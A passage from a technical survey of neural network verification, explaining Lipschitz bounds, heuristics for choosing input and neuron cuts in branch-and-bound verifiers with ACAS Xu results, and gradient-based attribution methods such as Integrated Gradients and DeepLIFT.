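The worst-case slope times the width, S_i, is also hard to compute. It is closely related to the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the output per unit of distance between two points in the box and so depends on how one measures distance. If every input is rescaled so that its interval has width 1, S_i is the largest absolute slope with respect to input i in the box. If the distance is then the sum of the absolute changes in all the inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest S_i. If the distance is the largest absolute change in any input, the constant is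 the maximum over the box of the sum of the absolute slopes, which is at most S_1 + … + S_d.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended this result to every standard distance measure. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard, a result Froese, Grillo and colleagues credit partly to Jordan and Dimakis. Approximating a network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard with one hidden layer.

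Having few inputs helps, but not enough to make going through every linear piece practical. Froese and colleagues describe a method that solves a linear program on each piece. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(kd) pieces. This bound is polynomial in n when k and d are fixed, but for ACAS Xu it is 50^30, or about 10^51.

The problem is easy for some kinds of network. Froese and colleagues show that the largest slope with respect to any single input can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks, which can only compute convex functions. F is input-convex, but ACAS Xu's networks are not.

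### Better bounds on the slopes

Jordan and Dimakis nevertheless compute exact Lipschitz constants for small networks. Their method, LipMIP, encodes both the forward and the backward pass as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron's state. This excludes impossible activation patterns. They use the exact values to measure the error of faster methods on two kinds of network. One distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, with each pixel varying by up to 0.1. The other has ten inputs and is trained on synthetic data, and its inputs range over the whole unit cube.

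| Method | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at randomly sampled points | −42% | −33% |
| Linear programming relaxation of LipMIP | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip, a layer-by-layer gradient bound | +63% | +388% |
| Product of the layers' norms | +213% | +997% |

As expected, sampling gradients underestimated the overall Lipschitz constant, and the bounds overestimated it. These errors would affect a ranking of inputs only to the extent that they differ between inputs, which the experiment did not measure. Fast-Lip, which works much like ReluVal's backward pass, took one or two milliseconds, compared with 69 seconds for LipMIP on the digits and 39 seconds on the synthetic data.

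*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) tightens the layer-by-layer bound. If the output's slope with respect to a neuron has a known sign, the sign of a weight alone determines which state of that neuron gives the highest slope for a particular input. RecurJac fixes the neuron in that state and merges its layer with the next one, which leaves a shallower network to bound, and then repeats the process.

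This prevents a neuron in the merged layers from being on in one path and off in another. For ReLU(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x)), RecurJac computes a slope of exactly 0 for x, so x and y no longer tie. But it still treats different neurons as independent, so for the earlier network whose k layers each compute ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), it gives the same interval as ReluVal, [0, 2^k].

RecurJac's Lipschitz bounds were sometimes orders of magnitude lower than Fast-Lip's on small boxes. On large boxes, RecurJac's bounds levelled off at the value for the worst activation pattern, because almost any neuron could be on or off. The extra accuracy is therefore greatest on small boxes, even though it matters most for the ranking on large ones. For a ten-layer image classifier, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds and the fast baseline took 2.4.

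RecurJac falls back on plain intervals when the sign of a slope is unknown. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) improves this step. If J is the slope arriving at an unstable neuron and s is the neuron's own slope, the backward pass needs bounds on J × s with s in [0, 1]. The product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is ReLU(J), so a chord bounds it from above, as in CROWN. The lower limit is −ReLU(−J), which another chord bounds from below. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Their method can also tighten the result by splitting unstable neurons into their on and off cases.

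| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | With neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 128 neurons per layer | 49.4 | 47.2 | 35.7 | 28.7 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, six-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | not run |

On a smaller version of the synthetic network, with 32 neurons per layer, LipMIP computed the exact value, 12.13. The method of Shi and colleagues gave 12.28 and RecurJac gave 12.38, so both were nearly exact. The methods differ much more on larger networks, where the true values are unknown. Even the lowest bound for the CIFAR-10 network, about a million, is probably far too loose to be useful.

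The tighter bounds also identify more monotonic inputs. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, then varied one feature of each person across its full range. They proved that the prediction rises with age for 40% of the people, up from 32% with RecurJac's bounds. For hours worked per week, the figure rose from 95% to 98%, and for capital gains from 0% to 5%.

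Most later work has made slope bounds easier to compute or more general. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that the verifier can add the chain rule to its description of a network and then bound the gradient like any other output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds each slope by linear functions of the inputs instead of constants, which shows where in the box the slope could be large. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) still uses intervals but also covers smooth activation functions.

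Semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices, can capture relations between neurons that interval methods ignore. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use it to bound the local Lipschitz constant and give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. The full problem is intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input of interest.

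*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) breaks the semidefinite program into one small problem per layer, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. At each layer, it uses the Lipschitz bound for the preceding layers to limit the values that can enter each neuron, which narrows the range of the neuron's slope. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the method merges that layer into the next one. Its bounds approach the norm of the gradient at the centre as the region shrinks, as they should once all the neurons are stable.

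None of these methods would change the smear ranking of F, because ReluVal's intervals already give the exact steepest slopes, which are 1 for a, 1 for b and 0.75 for c. To rank input a first, a score would also have to account for how far each slope extends.

Zhang and colleagues use one such method to prove that a classifier's decision cannot change near a given input. Instead of multiplying the steepest slope in the whole region by its radius, they compute a slope bound for each smaller radius and integrate. The same idea works for a single input. Let M_i(r) be a bound on the slope when x_i is within r of the middle of its interval and the other inputs are anywhere in the box. Then

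R_i ≤ 2 × (the integral of M_i(r) from r = 0 to w_i/2)

The factor of 2 allows for changes on both sides of the middle. For b, the slope is 0 up to a distance of 1.5 and at most 1 from there to 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores for a and c remain 2 and 0.75, so a ranks first, and the scores are still upper bounds on the one-at-a-time ranges. The disadvantage is that the verifier needs several backward passes for every input, and with that much computation it could try the cuts directly.

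### How quickly the slopes change

If a network's gradient is nearly constant across the box, even the crude scores will be accurate. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how much gradients vary in networks with random initial weights. They computed the slope at 256 points between −2 and 2 for networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the slope changed like a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the slopes at neighbouring points were almost uncorrelated.

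Their analysis explains why. Take two inputs for which half the neurons in each layer are on, with a quarter on for both, as if coin flips had decided the states. The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is then

1/2^L

where L is the number of layers between the neuron in question and the output. Six layers, the depth of ACAS Xu, would reduce the correlation to under 2%. For inputs close together, more neurons are on for both and the correlation is higher, so the formula describes large boxes better than small ones.

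Residual networks, in which connections skip over layers, keep much more of the correlation than ordinary networks do. With batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, the correlation in a residual network falls only as 1/√L. In an ordinary network, batch normalization makes neurons more likely to be unstable on a large box. Most neurons in the fiftieth layer were on for about half the inputs with batch normalization, whereas almost all were either on for every input or off for every input without it.

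These results are for untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, but did not measure by how much. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from trained classifiers of handwritten digits. Their networks had 2 to 10 layers, with 20 neurons per hidden layer, and used leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 0.3 instead of 0 for negative inputs. For each of 500 images, they found the largest region in which at least one pixel's slope provably never reaches zero. With two layers, this region was the entire input space, and it shrank steadily as they added layers. Part of the shrinkage may come from looser bounds in deeper networks rather than from changes in the gradients.

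Training also affects how steep the slopes are. Jordan and Dimakis found that the exact Lipschitz constant of a small network rose during training, as did the absolute error of the faster estimates. Penalizing large weights made the constant higher than using no penalty, although one might expect it to flatten the network. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs to the training data, kept the constant lowest. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training also helped digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer. It increased the radius within which RecurJac could guarantee that the network would not confuse the correct digit with the runner-up, from 0.023 to 0.116 with three layers and from 0.021 to 0.074 with four.

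The number of inputs, d, also affects the scores, because more inputs tend to make more neurons unstable. A first-layer neuron with random, normally distributed weights and no bias is unstable if varying the inputs within the box can outweigh its value at the centre. That value grows only as √d, because positive and negative terms partly cancel, while the largest possible variation grows as d, because some corner of the box pushes every term in the same direction.

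| Variation, relative to an input's typical size | Unstable with 5 inputs | Unstable with 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ±1% | about 1% | about 18% |
| ±10% | about 13% | about 97% |

These shares are only a rough guide, because trained weights are not random. They suggest that a box that looks small for each pixel of an image can make nearly all first-layer neurons unstable, while a box of the same relative size leaves most first-layer neurons stable in a network with five inputs. Later layers tend to have more unstable neurons than this calculation suggests, because their pre-activation bounds include the slack from earlier layers.

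## Scores that count the slack an input causes

Even an exact measure of influence can lead to a poor cut, because the input that moves the output most is not always the one that makes the bounds loose. The function

g = ReLU(3y) + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

separates the two. Let x range over [−1, 1] and y over [0, 1]. Two different neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output layer subtracts one from the other. So g is simply 3y, its true range is [0, 3], and x has no influence on it. A verifier could easily detect two identical neurons and remove them, but pairs that almost cancel cause nearly the same slack and are harder to find.

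The neuron that computes ReLU(3y) is always on and causes no slack. The other two are unstable, and the verifier relaxes each one on its own. For an upper bound on g, CROWN replaces the first with its chord, (x + 1)/2, and the second with a lower line of slope 0 or 1. (The areas are equal here, so either slope is possible.) The result is

g ≤ 3y + x/2 + 1/2

or

g ≤ 3y − x/2 + 1/2

and both have a maximum of 4. The lower bound is −1 for the same reason. The computed range, [−1, 4], is therefore 2 wider than the true one, and x causes all of this slack.

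| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time range | 0 | 3 |
| Smear value | 2 | 3 |
| Upper relaxation coefficient times width | 1 | 3 |
| Slack that remains after halving the interval | 0 | 2 |

Unlike on example F, both scores rank the inputs correctly by influence, but following either one leads to the useless cut. Cutting x at 0 instead makes its two neurons stable on each half, so a method that tracks linear expressions gives exact bounds.

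Suppose the verifier has to prove that g stays below 3.4. If it cuts x first, the proof takes 3 boxes, counting the original. The smear rule cuts y first and x second, which takes 5 boxes. The coefficient rule cuts y twice before x, which takes 7. With parallel lines, the coefficient of x is zero, so the coefficient rule never cuts x. The upper bound on the piece that contains y = 1 stays at 3.5, and the proof never finishes.

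### Direct and indirect influence

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that cutting an input's range can tighten the output bounds directly, or it can make some neurons stable and so remove slack. An input's direct influence comes from its own coefficient in the output bound, and its indirect influence comes from the slack it causes at unstable neurons. In g with parallel lines, y has only direct influence and x has only indirect influence.

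A cut leaves a fixed linear function's bound unchanged on one of the two halves, so direct influence alone cannot tighten their combined bounds.

Splitting an input's interval because of the input's direct influence can still help when a property requires only that one of several conditions hold at each point. Suppose the verifier has to show that, for every y in [0, 1], either y − 0.6 or 0.4 − y is negative. This is true, but even exact bounds on each expression over the whole interval do not prove it, because neither expression is negative throughout. Bounds on each half of the interval do prove it, because y − 0.6 is negative on the lower half and 0.4 − y is negative on the upper half. Several ACAS Xu properties have this form. For example, to show that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, the verifier must show that some other score is lower at each point, and that score can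 differ from point to point.

When slack is the obstacle, however, the score should reflect where the slack comes from. Kern and colleagues object to both gradient and width for this reason. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* likewise argues that the relaxed neurons cause the error, so a rule for choosing cuts should use information about those neurons instead of a gradient from input to output.

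### Adding up the effects on unstable neurons

In linear programming, the shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best value changes as the constraint loosens. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* finds each neuron's pre-activation bounds by solving two linear programs whose constraints include the sides of the input box. The solver returns the shadow prices along with each solution, so they take almost no extra computation. The shadow price of a side gives the rate at which the neuron's bound changes as that side moves. For neurons beyond the first layer, the method also computes how the chords of earlier neurons would change, since each chord depends on its neuron's bounds.

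To score input i, the method moves one side of the box to the middle of that input's interval and uses the rates to estimate new bounds l'_j and u'_j for every hidden neuron j. The score is

L_i = −(sum over j of max(0, u'_j) × min(0, l'_j))

and the verifier cuts the input with the lowest score. A stable neuron adds nothing to the sum. An unstable neuron adds u'_j |l'_j|, which is twice the area of the triangle between its chord and the graph of the ReLU. L_i is therefore an estimate of how much relaxation error would remain after the cut.

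The estimate covers only one half of the input interval. For ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], lowering the upper bound of x to 0 turns the neuron off and gives a perfect score of 0, but the neuron is still unstable on the other half, [0, 1].

Kern and colleagues use a simpler sum that requires no linear programs. Their verifier, DPNeurifyFV, already has two linear functions of the inputs that bound the value entering each neuron. Let a_ij and b_ij be the coefficients of input i in the lower and upper function for neuron j. Halving the interval of input i raises the neuron's lower bound by |a_ij| w_i / 2 on one of the halves, and reduces its upper bound by |b_ij| w_i / 2 on one of them. The score adds up these improvements:

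s_i = sum over unstable j of (w_i / 2) × (|a_ij| + |b_ij|)

This score also multiplies width by coefficient, but it takes the coefficients from the bounds on the hidden neurons instead of the bound on the output. For g, each of the two neurons that x feeds contributes 2, so x scores 4. The only neuron that y feeds is stable, so y scores 0.

Neither sum includes each neuron's effect on the output. If we multiply the output weights of x's two neurons by 0.01, the slack in g falls from 2 to 0.02, but both scores stay the same.

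Kern and colleagues' score also gives a barely unstable neuron as much weight as one that switches in the middle of its interval. Suppose we replace ReLU(3y) in g with ReLU(5y − 0.01). The new neuron is off for only a tiny part of the interval, and the gap between its chord and the ReLU is at most 0.01. But the replacement raises y's score from 0 to 5, above x's score of 4. The shadow-price score avoids this mistake because the product of the neuron's bounds is only 0.05 in magnitude.

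### Following the slack to the output

A score can weight each neuron by the amount of its error that reaches the output. Henriksen and Lomuscio developed such a score in *DEEPSPLIT* for choosing which neuron to split. Their verifier bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The vertical gap between the lines is the neuron's error, and the verifier tracks how much of it reaches each later neuron and the output.

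Splitting a neuron removes its own error from the output, which Henriksen and Lomuscio call the direct effect. Splitting also reduces the error from later neurons by tightening their bounds, which is the indirect effect.

Let e_hk be the error from neuron h that reaches neuron k, whose bounds are l_k and u_k. If the error is positive, splitting h lowers u_k by about e_hk. Neuron k would become stable if u_k fell to 0, so the method estimates that the split removes the fraction

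α_hk = e_hk / u_k

of neuron k's error. If e_hk is negative, it pushes down the lower bound instead, and the formula uses l_k in place of u_k. The total score of neuron h is

s(h) = direct effect of h + sum over later k of α_hk s(k)

Each score depends only on the scores of later neurons, so one pass from the last layer to the first computes them all. Neurons in the last hidden layer have no indirect effect.

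Henriksen and Lomuscio extend the formula to inputs. An input has no error of its own, so its direct effect is zero. Its fraction for neuron k is the share of the neuron's interval that a cut would remove:

α_ik = |c_ik| w_i / (2(u_k − l_k))

where c_ik is the coefficient of input i in the linear expression for neuron k. The printed formula omits the absolute value, but without it a negative coefficient would reduce the score even though the cut narrows the interval just as much.

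Teuber and colleagues' verifier, VeryDiff, also scores inputs by their estimated influence on the output bounds. It checks whether two networks behave alike, such as a network and a copy with some weights removed. As VeryDiff computes its zonotope bounds, it carries forward two matrices of influence estimates, much as forward-mode differentiation carries derivatives. This takes two extra matrix multiplications per layer.

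*Out of the Shadows* differentiates the size of the output bounds themselves. It measures the size of the output zonotope by its F-radius, the square root of the sum of its squared generator entries. With r_i for half the width of input i, the score is

s_i = r_i × ∂(F-radius)/∂r_i

This derivative, called the enclosure gradient, measures how the output bounds grow as the input's interval widens. It covers direct influence, through the input's own generator entry, and indirect influence, through the entries that unstable neurons add. The same formula gives a score for a neuron, with r_i as the radius of the neuron's error.

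Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, estimate the reduction in slack explicitly. Their networks use polynomials in Bernstein form, a way of writing a polynomial that makes it easy to bound, instead of ReLUs. The method bounds each activation with parallel lines, so the gap between the lower and upper linear bounds on the output is a constant, with one term for each neuron:

gap = sum over j of θ_j, where θ_j = |Λ_j| β_j

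β_j is the vertical gap between the neuron's two lines, and Λ_j is the coefficient of the neuron's value in the output bound. This decomposition is exact. The estimate comes in when the method predicts how a cut would change each term.

Let S_ji be the share of neuron j's interval width that comes from input i. Halving the input's interval multiplies the width of the neuron's interval by about 1 − S_ji/2. For a smooth activation, the gap β_j shrinks roughly with the square of that width, so the estimated reduction is

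sum over j of θ_j (1 − (1 − S_ji/2)²)

Halving the interval of neuron j itself removes about three quarters of θ_j. The two estimates are on the same scale, so the program can compare the best input with the best neuron and halve the interval of whichever has the larger estimated reduction.

The square does not carry over to ReLU networks. A ReLU's gap is −ul/(u − l), which only halves if both bounds move halfway to zero, but disappears completely if the cut lands exactly on the kink. The formula still gives a usable ranking for g:

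| Score for g | x | y | Input to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow prices (lowest is best) | 0 | 2 | x |
| Sum over unstable neurons | 4 | 0 | x |
| Indirect effect on the upper bound | 0.25 | 0 | x |
| Enclosure gradient | 0.08 | 1.46 | y |
| Estimated gap reduction | 0.75 | 0 | x |

The enclosure gradient favors the useless cut. The F-radius of g's output bounds is √(9r_y² + r_x²/8), which depends mostly on y's direct influence, and squaring the entries increases the larger term's share. A score that combines direct influence and slack can still favor the wrong input if the direct part is large enough.

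### How much these scores saved

The experiment in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* comes closest to a fair test against the smear value. It compared two versions of the verifier that both computed bounds by linear programming and differed only in how they chose cuts. The table gives the number of boxes each version examined on the ACAS Xu properties that both could finish. For property 2, it covers only the 30 networks that both versions solved.

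| Property | Smear value | Shadow prices | Time relative to smear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 87% |
| 2 | 799 | 553 | 87% |
| 3 | 464 | 164 | 36% |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 92% |
| 5 | 491 | 369 | 88% |
| 8 | 95 | 245 | 122% |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 79% |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 77% |

With a limit of three hours per network, the shadow-price version also ran out of time on fewer tasks, three compared with six for the smear version. But on most properties it saved less than a quarter of the running time, so the smear value was a reasonable guide to slack here. Linear programming gives tight bounds, so there may have been less slack to find with a better score.

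Property 8 is the exception. It applies to a single network and is false for it. The search stops at the first counterexample, so the result depends partly on which region the verifier explores first.

Kern and colleagues' score had a larger effect. DPNeurifyFV proved 133 ACAS Xu properties in 39.9 seconds with the score and 132 in 245.6 seconds without it. The time to find violations in the 45 tasks that have them fell from 100.2 to 12.8 seconds.

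The paper does not name the rule the program used in the second case. DPNeurifyFV is built on ZoPE, a verifier that halves the widest input, so the fallback is probably the widest-interval rule. If so, the experiment shows that the new score is better than width, but not that it is better than the smear value. ZoPE itself proved 132 properties in 124.4 seconds, about half the time DPNeurifyFV took without the new score.

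Tighter bounds again mattered more than the choice of cut. DPNeurifyFV treats the outputs of some neurons as new variables, so that these variables can cancel in later layers, as in x − x. Without them, it proved only 124 properties and took 1,254 seconds.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the indirect effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Their verifier solved the same 75 tasks with and without the indirect effect, but including it reduced the time from 429.9 to 31.6 seconds and the average number of branches from 174,040 to 8,643. This is the clearest evidence that indirect influence matters, although the test did not isolate input cuts. The verifier considers cutting inputs only near the top of the search tree, so that it eventually splits every neuron if necessary and is certain to finish.

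*Out of the Shadows* compares the enclosure gradient with the local gradient at the centre of the box. Either gradient can be used to choose neurons as well as inputs. The networks in the safenlp benchmark classify sentences.

| | ACAS Xu, local | ACAS Xu, enclosure | safenlp, local | safenlp, enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 98.4% | 99.5% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| Average number of subproblems | 8,580 | 620 | 6,334 | 1,478 |
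| Largest number of subproblems | 430,403 | 36,134 | 177,123 | 138,367 |
| Average time | 1.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |

On ACAS Xu, the enclosure gradient reduced the average number of subproblems by a factor of 14. A few hard tasks strongly affect that average, and the hardest accounts for about a quarter of all the subproblems the local gradient needed. The average time fell by a factor of only about two, probably because the program processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

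The choice of score had a larger effect than the paper's main contribution, a method that removes provably safe parts of the input set before the next cut. With the enclosure gradient, that method reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 1,611 to 652.

The enclosure gradient does well here despite failing on g, possibly because inputs with strong direct influence often cause much of the slack too, as y does in N on box B. The local gradient is also a weak baseline because it can be zero for an influential input. *Out of the Shadows* reports no comparison with the smear value or relaxation coefficients.

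No one has tested VeryDiff's score in a comparable way. Teuber and colleagues report a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN on networks that classify particle jets, but much of that speedup probably comes from bounding the difference between the two networks directly. They leave a detailed analysis of the cutting rule to future work.

### Why input scores matter less as inputs multiply

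Albool and Shoukry explain why cutting inputs works poorly in high dimensions. For each neuron, the shares S_ji of all the inputs add up to 1. If each neuron depends on all d inputs to a similar degree, each share is about 1/d, so halving one input's interval barely narrows any neuron's interval.

The same happens with ReLUs. Take a neuron that adds up d inputs, each in [−1, 1], so that its bounds are [−d, d] and its gap is d/2. After a cut on any one input, the bounds are [−d, d − 1] on one half and [−d + 1, d] on the other. The gap on each half is d(d − 1)/(2d − 1), so the cut removes the fraction

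1/(2d − 1)

of the neuron's slack. The table compares this with the reduction that Albool and Shoukry's formula predicts for a smooth activation when all the shares are equal.

| Inputs | Removed from the ReLU's gap | Predicted for a smooth activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 11% | 19% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 784 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

An input cut affects every neuron a little, while a neuron cut removes most of one neuron's term in the gap. By Albool and Shoukry's estimates, cutting a neuron in a network with five inputs is better than cutting an input only if the neuron accounts for at least about 25% of the total gap. Few of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network are likely to reach that threshold. With 784 inputs, the threshold falls to 0.17%. The average contribution in a network with 400 neurons is 0.25%, so some neuron is always a better choice than any input. The program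 therefore switches from inputs to neurons as the number of inputs d grows, although no parameter of its rule depends on d.

The ranking also matters less when every input causes about the same small part of the slack, because the best cut is then hardly better than a random one, however accurate the score. A good ranking can still help when a few inputs have much wider intervals or larger weights than the rest, because their shares of the slack remain large.

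Neuron cuts can help when there are many inputs, because the value entering a first-layer neuron is then usually near the middle of its interval. Albool and Shoukry show that, for d inputs drawn uniformly from the box, the interval is between √12 and √(12d) times as wide as the standard deviation of that value. The ratio is √(12d) when all the inputs contribute equally.

BernBRS uses this by cutting a neuron's interval down to the band within four standard deviations of the mean. With 784 equal contributions, the band covers about 8% of the interval but contains nearly all the inputs. With five, the band would be wider than the interval. The program makes the cut only if the band is less than half as wide as the interval, which requires at least 22 inputs when they contribute equally.

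BernBRS estimates the band from random samples, but this does not affect soundness, because it keeps the two ends of the interval as separate subproblems. It can also restrict several neurons in one step. Dividing the intervals of p neurons into three parts each would normally give 3^p combinations, but BernBRS creates at most 2p + 1 subproblems because it sets aside the two ends for one neuron at a time and continues only with the central part.

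Albool and Shoukry compared their program, BernBRS, with a method that cuts only inputs, on image classifiers in which every pixel could vary. Each program had to find regions of the input box where the network provably meets a target that about half of the box satisfies. The input-cutting method typically made about 4,000 cuts but certified no such region in any of the 108 runs. BernBRS made about 400 cuts and, on average, certified 85% of the target region for the easiest network and 2% for the hardest. The two programs also use different bounding techniques, so the choice of cut explains only part of the difference, but the complete failure of input cutting is consistent with the 1/d argument.

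### Cuts along any hyperplane

All the input scores assume that a cut has to follow one of the input axes. Hjort and Rezine, in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, drop this assumption. Their example is a network that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

with both inputs in [0, 1]. The output never exceeds 1. The first neuron is always on, but the second is unstable because it switches along the diagonal y = x. Symbolic bounds give an upper limit of 1.5.

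No sequence of ordinary cuts can prove that the output is at most 1. If a verifier halves x's interval n times and keeps the part nearest to 1, the upper bound on that part is

1 + 1/(2^n + 1)

The bound gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, even with cuts to y as well, because the box that contains the corner x = y = 1 always includes points on both sides of the diagonal. A property with some margin is easier to prove. Six cuts of each input lower the bound at the corner to 1.008, which is enough to show that the output stays below 1.01.

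One cut along the diagonal is enough to prove the original property. The second neuron is always on on one side, where the output is y, and always off on the other, where the output is x, so the output is at most 1 on both sides.

Fast bounding methods need a box, but a diagonal cut leaves two triangles. Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, therefore changes the coordinates to y − x and x + y, up to scaling, and solves linear programs to find the range of each new coordinate in each triangle. These linear programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they stay small even if the network is large.

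The new box is larger than the triangle, and the first bounds for the side where y is larger still reach 1.5. But the bounds in the new coordinates show that the second neuron is always on. The program then recomputes the bounds in the original coordinates with that neuron fixed on. The x terms cancel, so the output is y and its upper bound is exactly 1.

A neuron in the first layer switches along a single hyperplane, so DCut can separate its two states exactly. On box B, cuts along 2x + 3y = 0 and x + y = 0 would separate the three linear pieces of N. For a neuron in a later layer, DCut has only linear lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input. It creates up to three subproblems: one where the lower bound is positive, so the neuron is on; one where the upper bound is negative, so the neuron is off; and one between them where the state is still unknown. Because of this third region, the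 search may not always finish.

DCut ranks neurons instead of inputs. It works backwards through the network, scores each unstable neuron by its bounds and weights, and cuts along the hyperplane of the neuron with the highest score.

In tests on ACAS Xu, Hjort and Rezine found that DCut needed up to about 100 times fewer cuts than ReluVal and often built a shallower search tree. Some of this advantage may come from DCut's bounds, which use Neurify's parallel lines instead of ReluVal's constants. But each DCut step takes longer, because it solves linear programs and computes the bounds twice.

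## Gradients as explanations of a network's output

People also use slope scores to explain individual outputs of a network. A feature attribution method scores each input for its contribution to the output. For example, if a network labels a photograph, the scores show which pixels are responsible for the label.

The simplest such method is the saliency map, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013. It ranks the pixels by the size of the local gradient of the label's score. A common variant multiplies each input's gradient by the input's value:

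g_i × x_i

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify gradient times input by analogy with linear models, where people routinely inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature value. The gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient times input implicitly compares the input with an all-zero input. Each product is therefore again a slope multiplied by a distance, with x_i − 0 in place of the width w_i. For an affine function, the products add up to exactly f(x) − f(0).

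A verifier scores an input over a whole box of input vectors, while an attribution method scores it at one input vector. A wrong score only slows a verifier down, because its result still rests on a proof. A person reading a saliency map has no such proof, so a wrong ranking can lead them to a wrong belief about the network. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, for example, using attributions to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a network's recommendation.

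### Saturation

The standard example of a misleading gradient is a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the saliency map and gradient times input give x a score of 0, even though moving x from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This error is saturation, which also hid the influence of b in the function F. On the box [0, 2], the smear value of x is 2, which is too high. The relaxation coefficient with parallel lines is 1/2, which gives the correct score of 1.

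Gradient times input can also be far too high. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the score is 0. At x = 10.01 it is 10.01, although the output is only 0.01.

Measuring the effect of each input by setting it to zero does not necessarily solve the problem. Take

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2)

at x_1 = x_2 = 1, where the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one input at a time finds no influence for either. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. The one-at-a-time range on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] is 1 for each input, reached when the other input is 0.

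### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the gradient at x with an average. The user chooses a baseline x', such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from x' to x:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line)

The slope of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline 0 to x = 2, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is correct. In the two-input example, each input has an average slope of 1/2 over a distance of 1, so each gets half of the total change.

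The scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds for ReLU networks because the kinks take up a negligible part of almost any line. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies.

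In practice, a program estimates the average from 20 to 300 gradients. Too few gradients can miss a short steep stretch. If x is 100 instead of 2, only the first hundredth of the line has a nonzero slope. Twenty sample points at 2.5, 7.5 and so on all land on the flat part, so the estimated score is 0. With 300 evenly spaced points, three land on the slope and the estimate is exactly 1. Completeness helps catch the error, since the scores should add up to 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also identifies saturation along the path as a weakness of the method.

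The baseline affects the result too. An input that equals its baseline value gets a score of 0, whatever its gradient. With a black baseline, for example, every black pixel scores 0, even if the network's output depends on that pixel being black.

### DeepLIFT and the chord slope

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a reference input, but it computes a finite difference at each unit instead of following a path. The program runs the network on both inputs and records the value z that enters each ReLU. Under its Rescale rule, each ReLU has the multiplier

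(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z')) / (z − z')

where z' is the value for the reference input. A backward pass then uses these multipliers in place of derivatives. This is the formula for the chord slope, with the values at two points in place of the bounds l and u. The difference is that the chord covers every value the neuron can take in the box, while DeepLIFT ignores what happens at any third point.

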